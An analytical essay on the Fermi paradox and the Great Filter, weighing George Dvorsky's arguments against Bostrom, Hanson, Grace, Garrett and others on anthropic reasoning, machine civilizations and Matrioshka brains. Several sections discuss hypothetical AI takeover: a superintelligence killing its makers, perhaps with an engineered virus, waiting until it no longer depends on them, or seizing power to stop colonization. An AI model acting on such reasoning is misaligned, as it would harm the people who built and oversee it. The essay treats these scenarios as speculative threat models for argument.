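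The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Where Are They?* (2008) that the collapse of a society is not enough to explain the silence, because a species could collapse a thousand times, recover, and still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are also poor candidates, since some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. He thought the best candidate was a technology that virtually every advanced civilization discovers and that almost always leads to its destruction. By this reasoning, even a nuclear war is a doubtful filter if it leaves enough survivors to rebuild. Dvorsky admitted in his 2007 post that it was hard to believe that no civilization escapes.

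### Why alien life would be bad news

Bostrom hoped that space probes would find Mars sterile. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, it would presumably have started on millions of others, so the origin of life would be unlikely to be the filter. Fossils of complex animals would be worse than bacteria, because they would rule out more of the early steps as the filter and make it more likely that the filter is still ahead of us.

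A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an early filter and a late one are equally likely at first, and the chance of finding independent life nearby is 1 in 100 if the filter is early and 1 in 2 if it is late. After a discovery, the probability of a late filter is:

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 98%

A search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a late filter from 50% to 34%. These numbers apply only to life with a separate origin. Rocks can carry microbes between planets, as Dvorsky had noted, so we would learn little about how often life begins from Martian bacteria related to those on Earth. Civilizations that chose never to expand would be just as hard to see as those that destroyed themselves, so a 98% chance of a late filter doesn't mean a 98% chance of destruction.

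One reader of Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008) argued, contrary to Bostrom, that complex life elsewhere would be very good news because it would mean that the galaxy had been hospitable for a long time, like a rainforest. That is a fair point about natural dangers, but the more often complex life arises, the harder it is to explain why none of it has spread, unless something stops it later.

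Dvorsky also counted habitable planets as bad news, and cited those of Gliese 581, a red dwarf about 20 light years away. Planet c, which astronomers announced in 2007 as possibly habitable, gets more than twice as much starlight per square metre as the Earth and is probably much too hot. In 2014 Paul Robertson and colleagues concluded that d and g, two candidates that had looked more promising, were effects of the star's magnetic activity rather than planets. Losing these examples matters little to the argument, because astronomers have since found rocky planets in the habitable zones of other stars, and a habitable planet completes only the first of Hanson's nine steps.

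### The self-sampling assumption and the Doomsday Argument

Dvorsky also had a statistical reason for expecting the filter to be ahead of us. He wrote that the self-sampling assumption, which he had also used in his 2006 calculation, "strongly indicates" this. He reasoned that if we are typical, complex life is common and the filter comes later.

This fails for the same reason as the 2006 calculation. As Bostrom points out, every observer finds that intelligent life arose on its own planet, whether that happens on a large share of planets or on one in a million billion.

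Dvorsky's conclusion would follow from a different rule, the self-indication assumption, which gives a possible world more weight the more observers it contains in one's own situation. Suppose two histories of the galaxy are equally plausible. In one, a thousand species reach our stage and all die out, while in the other a single species gets this far and goes on to expand. If the species have similar populations, the rule makes the first history a thousand times as likely as the second. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, used this rule in *SIA doomsday* (2010) to argue that the filter is ahead. Her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), compares three such rules. Two reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, but the self-sampling assumption, which Dvorsky used, gives mixed results. The self-indication assumption is controversial because it favours any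 theory with more observers like us, so a philosopher could conclude that the universe is crowded without observing it.

Dvorsky also mentioned the Doomsday Argument, which applies self-sampling to everyone who will ever be born. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If the final total is 200 billion, our place in the order is unremarkable, but if it is 200 trillion, we are among the first 0.05%. Someone who began by thinking the two totals equally likely should now favour the smaller by a thousand to one.

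The self-indication assumption cancels this result exactly, because it makes the larger total a thousand times as likely to begin with. Dvorsky therefore cannot use that assumption to support a late filter and also keep the Doomsday Argument. Even if the Doomsday Argument works, it may limit only the number of humans. If machine minds are not in the group we are sampling from, the human series could end because machines replaced us, and they could then spread through the galaxy.

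### Machines that outlive their makers

Superintelligence is therefore different from everything else on Dvorsky's list. A nuclear war or a pandemic could leave nobody to build probes, but a machine that destroys its makers remains afterwards. It may expand even if its makers never did, since more matter and energy would help with almost any goal.

Grace made this objection in *SIA says AI is no big threat* (2010), pointing out that a superintelligence that reshaped the reachable universe would have passed the entire Great Filter. If we are about to build one, nobody else close enough for us to see can have built one, and the whole filter must be behind us. Hanson reached the same conclusion that year, writing that the disaster ahead could not be an unfriendly superintelligence "because that should be visible."

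Gregory Lewis, who quotes Hanson's remark in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015), concluded that believing in a late filter is a reason to doubt that AI is the main danger, and vice versa. If most civilizations at our stage died by building a superintelligence that then expanded, we would expect to see the results. But this does not make AI safe. Lewis noted that intelligent life might be almost impossibly rare and still have only a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. Grace's stronger claim, that the filter should make us consider an AI takeover less likely, depends largely on the self-indication assumption.

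Dvorsky's own descriptions of machine civilizations support the objection. He suggested that a malign superintelligence might send out berserker probes. He wrote at io9 in 2015 that an advancing wave of alien intelligence, probably in machine form, would convert practically everything in its path into something more useful. Such a machine would be at least as conspicuous as the species it replaced.

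However, if hostile machines had already reached the Earth, we would not be here, so every surviving observer will find that none has arrived. Observers might not get much warning either. A wave of machines that starts 50,000 light years away and moves at a tenth of the speed of light arrives 450,000 years after the first light from it, but at 99% of the speed of light the gap is only about 500 years. We might therefore see nothing even if such waves exist. But in that case superintelligence isn't keeping the universe empty, and the silence will last only until a wave reaches us.

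### Garrett's case for AI as the filter

The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) nevertheless proposed AI as the filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. He argues that AI advances much faster than spaceflight, which has to overcome limits on energy and materials and the harshness of space. A species would therefore build superintelligence before it had settlements that could survive a disaster at home. Garrett concludes that technological civilizations typically last only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other terms, the Drake equation becomes N = 0.01L, which for those lifespans gives one or two communicating civilizations in the galaxy at a time.

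That would explain why radio searches have found nothing, but not why no civilization has spread through the galaxy. N = 0.01L means that a new civilization appears every 100 years, or 45 million over the 4.5 billion years that Dvorsky allowed. For there to be at least an even chance that none of them ever filled the galaxy, the chance that any given civilization or its machines did so must be at most about one in 65 million.

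Garrett describes two ways in which AI could end a civilization. In the first, rival groups hand military decisions to AI before it becomes superintelligent, and a conflict escalates into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. This avoids Grace's objection, but it would have to happen almost everywhere and leave almost no one able to recover. In the second, a superintelligence kills its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus. Garrett concedes that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the absence of such civilizations as further evidence of a filter, but does not explain what would destroy the machines. He also hopes that settlements on other planets would protect a species, but a hostile superintelligence could reach them more easily than people could.

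Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, doubts that large language models will lead to superintelligence, because they do not sense and act in the physical world. He thinks systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning might lead to it, and that these could compete with us for resources. His timetable is a bigger problem for Garrett, because he expects humanity to develop self-replicating machines within about a century of inventing radio. A species might therefore be able to build probes before Garrett's 100 to 200 years have passed.

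Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, accepts that AI may destroy many civilizations early on. He sees the decisive threshold as an industry in space that AI can run, repair and extend with little help from its makers. Beyond that point, he argues, expansion takes so few resources that not every civilization would refuse it. Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes about 4.5 × 10^13 joules, roughly the solar energy that falls on one square kilometre in nine hours, ignoring losses and the energy needed to slow down. At one launch a year, a civilization could send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years in 10,000 years.

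AI could still be the filter if it usually destroyed civilizations before they reached this threshold. A system that killed its makers while it still depended on their power stations and chip factories would fail along with them. But nearly every civilization would have to be destroyed by an AI that could not yet replace it, and a superintelligence that could plan ahead would presumably wait until it no longer needed its makers.

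Ivliev also expects successful expansion to be quiet, with small probes that use little power. If so, machines that had replaced their makers could have spread without our noticing. Hanson argued that competition would favour colonists who used more of the resources they found, and that even probes built to destroy life would do better if they colonized the systems they visited. If Ivliev is right, Hanson was too confident that a hostile superintelligence would be visible. But if quiet machines fill the galaxy, no Great Filter stopped them from expanding.

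Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests another reason why machines might not expand. He proposes that the filter is falling populations. In his account, machines do more and more of the work but never become conscious, so they remain tools and stop once their makers are extinct. However, a machine could keep copying itself without being conscious if it had instructions to continue and the ability to carry them out. A single civilization that left such a machine running would be an exception to this pattern.

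### How Dvorsky's view changed

In 2007 Dvorsky rejected the Rare Earth hypothesis and called the idea that we are the first civilization "smug." The following April, when he discussed Bostrom's essay in *Nick Bostrom* (2008), he still thought the filter was probably ahead of us and described it as a technological event that "no species can avoid."

After joining io9, Dvorsky made the opposite case. Gizmodo's *The Great Filter theory suggests humans have already conquered the threat* calls it quite possible that we have already passed the filter, which would be exceptionally good news. Its leading candidate is the change from simple cells to complex ones, because life seems to have stayed at the earlier stage for 1.8 billion years. Bostrom also considered this a strong candidate, since the change took so long and seems to have happened only once. But Hanson had pointed out that complex cells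 need oxygen, which built up in the atmosphere only after iron in the oceans had slowly finished absorbing it. So some of the delay may have been a wait for oxygen rather than for an improbable accident. The Gizmodo article ends by warning that another filter may lie ahead, which is consistent with Bostrom's view that surviving one does not protect us from the next.

In 2015 Dvorsky was gloomier. He wrote that SETI should keep looking for civilizations at about our level of technology because, given the Fermi paradox, "this may be as far as any civilization gets." That is consistent with a Great Filter just ahead of us, but it conflicts with his argument against the zoo hypothesis in the same article, where he expects aliens to be superintelligences by now.

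## Machine civilizations that stay at home

Dvorsky's third post of August 2007 also offers an explanation that doesn't require civilizations to die out. A civilization becomes digital, gets everything it wants from computers near its own star, and never colonizes anything. "Why leave the local system when everything can be accomplished at home?" he asked in *The Fermi Paradox*.

The idea was at least a decade old. In August 1996, someone sent an email headed *Re: The great filter* in reply to a person who had asked why intelligent beings would explore cold, monotonous space if they could live in a richer virtual reality. The sender replied that this explanation works only if every species falls into the same trap. Dvorsky tried to show how much a civilization could do at home, and why every civilization might choose to stay there.

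### Computers the size of planets

A Jupiter brain is a computer made from all the matter of a large planet. A Matrioshka brain, which Robert Bradbury proposed in the 1990s, is a Dyson sphere that powers a computer. *Matrioshka Brain* (Eddison, Marsden and colleagues, 2017) describes it as layers of Dyson spheres around one star, nested like Russian dolls. The inner layer absorbs starlight, and each layer further out runs on the waste heat of the one inside it.

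Dvorsky cited three figures for the power of such machines. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, designed a computer the size of a sugar cube that would carry out 10^21 instructions per second. Bradbury estimated 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated an upper limit of 5 × 10^50 for what *Simulation Inferences* quotes him as calling the "ultimate laptop", which has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can change state at most 2E/πħ times a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Treating the whole kilogram as energy, with E = mc², gives:

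2 × 9.0 × 10^16 J ÷ (π × 1.05 × 10^−34 J s) ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 per second

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the same three figures in almost the same words. Dvorsky credited Bostrom when he reused the passage in *Welcome to the Machine, Part 3* (2009). Dvorsky presents all three figures as attempts at an upper bound, but Bostrom had offered Drexler's and Bradbury's as conservative estimates based on mechanisms we already understand. Dvorsky therefore made his own case look weaker than it was.

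Bostrom estimates that emulating a human brain takes between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. Bradbury's planet could therefore run at least 10^25 minds, and could replay the mental life of everyone who has ever lived in about a millionth of a second. Even much worse hardware would be enough for Dvorsky's argument. Eddison and colleagues calculate that a Matrioshka brain could produce 9 × 10^18 times as much power as the best supercomputer of 2017 used. At that computer's efficiency, this would support about 10^36 operations per second, enough for at least 10^19 minds.

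Energy limits computation long before matter does. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives the resulting limit at 300 kelvin as 3.5 × 10^13 bit operations per erg, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules each. If every operation erased a bit, Bradbury's planet would need 2.9 × 10^21 watts, 3,700 times the sunlight that falls on Jupiter. The Sun's whole output would support about 130,000 such planets, but not a single kilogram running at Lloyd's limit. Reversible computing, in which a machine never discards information, could avoid most of this energy use, although correcting errors still means erasing bits.

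### Life inside the machine

Dvorsky suggested that uploaded societies would live in these computers and be much less likely to destroy themselves there. They might run simulations for research, entertainment, or some ethical or social need. They might also take up what the philosopher David Pearce calls the Hedonistic Imperative and use technology to eliminate suffering. In Dvorsky's view, such a civilization could come to measure its success by the quality of its members' experience and lose interest in territory.

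One of his proposed uses, simulating a civilization's own ancestors, causes trouble for the rest of his argument. Bostrom writes the fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations as:

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I ÷ (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of civilizations that reach a postbiological stage, f_I is the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and N_I is the average number that each interested civilization runs. Suppose one civilization in a thousand reaches that stage, one in a thousand of those wants to run simulations, and each that does runs a billion. Then 99.9% of people like us are simulated. If we are among them, the empty sky would be part of the program, and we could infer nothing from it about real aliens. Dvorsky could reply that almost no civilization runs such simulations, but then he would have to explain why they all agree on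 that too.

Dvorsky drew on a prediction by Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularized the idea of the Singularity, to explain how such civilizations might survive over the long term. Vinge expected machine intelligences to build backup systems nearby, perhaps away from their home planet. Dvorsky added two other measures, shields against gamma-ray bursts and engineering to prolong the life of their star. He also cited the cosmologist John Barrow, who had shown that information processing could continue forever in an expanding universe under very strict conditions.

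Dvorsky accepted that the civilization would eventually have to move to a younger star. This weakens the stay-at-home explanation less than it might seem to, because, as Bostrom (1997) pointed out in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, a dying sun is a reason to move once but not to keep expanding. But the civilization must then be able to cross interstellar space, so only its preferences keep it at home.

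### Speed, cold and distance

Dvorsky supposed that a digital civilization would run billions or even trillions of times faster than a biological one, and would therefore lose its desire to deal with the outside world. To a mind running a billion times faster than ours, one second would feel like about 32 years. A signal to the nearest star takes 4.2 years, which would feel like 4.2 billion years. A probe flying there at a tenth of the speed of light would seem to take 42 billion years.

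To a mind that fast, however, distances within its own solar system would also seem enormous. Light takes 17 minutes to cross a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit, which would feel like about 32,000 years to a mind a billion times faster than a human's. A signal crosses a human brain in about a millisecond. For the faster mind to be as closely connected, light would have to cross it in a trillionth of a second, so it could be only 0.3 millimetres wide. A Matrioshka brain would therefore contain a huge number of separate minds, most of them too far apart to hold a conversation.

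Construction would also seem slow to sped-up minds. Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for surrounding the Sun takes about 31 years, which such minds would experience as 31 billion years. A civilization that speeds up before it builds its Matrioshka brain must be willing to wait that long for results, and one that builds first can also launch probes before it speeds up. Digital minds don't have to sit through the voyage either, because they can pause themselves until there is news. Dvorsky's argument from speed is therefore a poor explanation of why aliens would not expand, though it is a good one of why they would not talk to us.

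He took his "digital perspective" from *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), by Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury, who thank him for discussions. They start from the historian Steven Dick's principle that the drive to maintain and improve intelligence shapes the evolution of cultures. If so, advanced civilizations will want to compute efficiently, and since erasing a bit takes less energy at low temperatures, they will look for somewhere cold. At the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, 2.7 kelvin, a joule can erase about 110 times as many bits as it can at 300 kelvin.

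Ćirković and Bradbury concluded that civilizations would leave home, and expected them to drift towards the rim of the galaxy, where there is less starlight to warm their computers. In Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018), the physicist Frank Wilczek similarly suggests that the most advanced quantum computing works best where it is cold and dark, and that artificial minds may want to be left alone.

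The benefit of moving to the rim is modest. Doubling the distance from the galactic centre improves efficiency by 41%, according to Ćirković and Bradbury's formula for the outermost regions. The move makes sense only for civilizations that use very little power. One that used a whole star's output would gain almost nothing, because its own waste heat would set its temperature. It would need a sphere nearly 400 times as wide as the Earth's orbit to release the Sun's output at 20 kelvin, wherever in the galaxy it lived.

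Still, Ćirković and Bradbury share Dvorsky's doubts about galactic empires. They compare an advanced civilization to a compact, long-lived city-state. They suggest that once a mind is complex enough, communication delays make it hard to send an intelligent part of it far from the rest.

### The strong convergence hypothesis

This explains the silence only if it holds for every civilization. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), David Brin set the same requirement as Dvorsky and called it the "Principle of non-Exclusiveness". Dvorsky's answer was the strong convergence hypothesis, the idea that all sufficiently advanced civilizations end in the same state.

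Bostrom coined the term in his 1997 essay while discussing the Fermi paradox. He too found it hard to believe that no civilization would ever launch a self-replicating probe. But the technology for colonizing space might arrive around the same time as superintelligence, which would change how civilizations make decisions. If there were a sound reason not to colonize, every superintelligence might discover it, then seize power or persuade its government not to colonize. Even if probes had already left, a superintelligence could build faster ships and catch them.

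Bostrom never said what the sound reason might be, and offered the scenario only as a possibility to keep in mind. In the same essay he gave two reasons to expand. Colonizing space can give a civilization more of whatever it values, and staying put leaves it exposed to any aggressive neighbour. He also described a rival "divergent track" hypothesis, in which civilizations settle into a small number of different end states. In his example, one of two religions takes over each civilization and then rebuilds the universe to glorify its god, so civilizations could converge perfectly and still all expand.

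Dvorsky appealed to natural selection instead of Bostrom's shared reason. In *The problem with 99.9 % of so-called 'solutions' to the Fermi Paradox*, he argued that civilizations that fail to adapt die out, so far fewer kinds of post-Singularity minds survive than we can imagine. He thought we would reach a real explanation of the silence by working out which machine minds allow a civilization, or a single ruling intelligence, to continue.

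Survival must narrow the range somewhat, but it removes only fatal traits, and Dvorsky gave no reason to think that colonizing is fatal. Selection is more likely to favour it. If a civilization at a single star has a 1% chance of destruction every million years, its chance of surviving 500 million years is below 1%. A civilization with ten outposts that face the same risk independently has a one in 10^20 chance of losing all ten in the same million years, and it can replace any it loses. The oldest civilizations should therefore mostly be those that spread.

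The pressures Dvorsky listed also conflict. Communication delays favour a compact civilization, the need to shed heat favours a large one, and self-preservation favours keeping a copy somewhere else. He conceded that the hard part would be predicting what these constraints lead to, so he identified the kind of answer he needed but did not show that one exists.

Agreeing not to colonize would not be enough either, because every civilization would also need a way to enforce the ban. Bostrom made this point in 2003 about a moral ban on ancestor simulations. In *Still more Fermi's Paradox*, a forum contributor called Arenamontanus calculated how strong the convergence must be, in reply to Erenthia's proposal that all civilizations hide. Arenamontanus argued that civilizations from at least five million galaxies could have reached ours by now. If each galaxy had produced just one, and 99.999%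 of them kept quiet, there would still be 50 exceptions.

The futurist John Smart assumes an even stronger convergence. His transcension hypothesis is that advanced civilizations always turn inward, building smaller and denser computers until these resemble black holes and the civilization can no longer be seen. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI The Transcension Hypothesis* describes such civilizations as transforming into something that conventional SETI could not recognize. Smart's civilizations would be harder to find than Dvorsky's because a large black hole gives off almost no heat, but nobody knows how to compute with one.

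Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) gives a reason to expect such uniformity. Evolution is unpredictable, but organisms develop along a set course, and intelligence might too if universes reproduce and undergo selection. The analogy is weak. Embryos develop alike because they inherit instructions that selection has refined over many generations, and we have no evidence that our universe inherited anything.

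### Why stop at one star?

Dvorsky called both of his solutions unsatisfactory. He admitted that life in a computer and waves of colonization "are not either/or scenarios", and that one civilization might do both. A civilization that wants more computing power has a good reason to do both, since a second star doubles the energy available. Ćirković and Bradbury assume that advanced civilizations will seek the greatest computing capacity they can get, whether they live for pleasure or for achievement. It is hard to see why such a civilization would ignore more than 200 billion other stars.

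Scientific American's *Social Distancing on a Cosmic Scale* suggests that an advanced intelligence would find other worlds dangerous and boring, so it would build itself an artificial heaven and stay there, much as people stayed indoors during the COVID-19 pandemic. But the dangers in the article, such as cosmic rays and the lack of breathable air on Mars, mainly threaten living bodies, and a civilization of uploaded minds could send machines.

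A more promising reply is that every civilization must eventually stop growing. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. If that grew by 1% a year, we would need the Sun's entire output in about 3,100 years and the output of two Suns 70 years later. Colonizing faster wouldn't help for long, because ships can't exceed the speed of light and exponential growth soon overtakes expansion at any fixed speed. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum argued in 2009 that we may have found no other civilizations because none can sustain such growth. In 2022 Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett proposed that a fast-growing planetary civilization eventually meets crises faster than it can innovate its way out of them, and then either collapses or deliberately chooses stability over growth.

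But a civilization that gives up rapid growth can still spread beyond one star. If every settled star founded one colony every million years, the number of colonies would grow by only 0.00007% a year. The 38 doublings needed to fill the galaxy would take only 38 million years. Even if each new colony took another million years to reach its destination, filling the galaxy would take less than 80 million years.

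A civilization that stopped at one star would still give off waste heat, and Ćirković and Bradbury thought that looking for it was SETI's best chance of success. The evidence here is more consistent with Dvorsky's view, because Project Hephaistos searched so few of the galaxy's stars that it could have missed thousands of Matrioshka brains. Some would also be too cold for that search to detect. A sphere that released the Sun's output at 30 kelvin would emit mostly at wavelengths near 100 micrometres, while the WISE telescope could detect wavelengths only up to about 22 micrometres. Such a sphere could do ten times as much computing per joule as one at 300 kelvin, but would need 10,000 times the surface area.

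Abandoned Matrioshka brains would probably not last long enough for us to find many. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) discusses work by the astronomer Brian Lacki on swarms of collectors around stars. Once nobody steers the collectors, they start to collide and grind one another to dust. In a nearly complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, with collectors on randomly crossing orbits, the first collisions would come within about a year.

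Civilizations may also be waiting. In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed the aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through hot weather. They calculated that, because the universe cools as it expands, a civilization could do up to 10^30 times as much computing if it saved its energy for the far future. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting gains nothing. A computer has to export the disorder it creates, but it doesn't have to wait for the cosmic background to cool, because the universe still contains plenty of matter that can absorb disorder just as efficiently today.

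Even if waiting were worthwhile, a sleeping civilization would have to protect the matter it was saving. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Sandberg about the idea, notes that it would probably want to pull galaxies together before cosmic expansion carried them out of reach, and we see no sign of that. It might instead have left outposts throughout the universe to stop others from using its supplies, but it would have had to colonize the universe before going to sleep.
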